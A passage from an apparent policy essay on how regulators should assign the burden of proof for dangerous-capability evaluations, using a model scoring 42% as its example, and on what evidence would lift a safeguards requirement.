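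The burden can also fall hardest on developers that disclose the most. A developer that publishes a 42% score with gaps will get a list of questions, while a competitor that publishes nothing will get none. The remedy is to make the developer of any model with similar general ability show that the danger is ruled out, whether or not it has published a report. The regulator would assume the danger was not ruled out until then, so the competitor that published nothing would start in a worse position.

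The burden should also depend on what the developer claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a lighter burden for early-stage work than for safety claims, which need adversarial or independent checking.

For the 42% model, a reasonable regulator would require safeguards now and state in advance what evidence would lift the requirement. It might lift the requirement if tests of a version without safeguards give a 95% range that ends below 50%, and the last round of documented elicitation barely raised the result. The regulator should also set itself a deadline to reply, so that a developer that answers the questions doesn't wait indefinitely.
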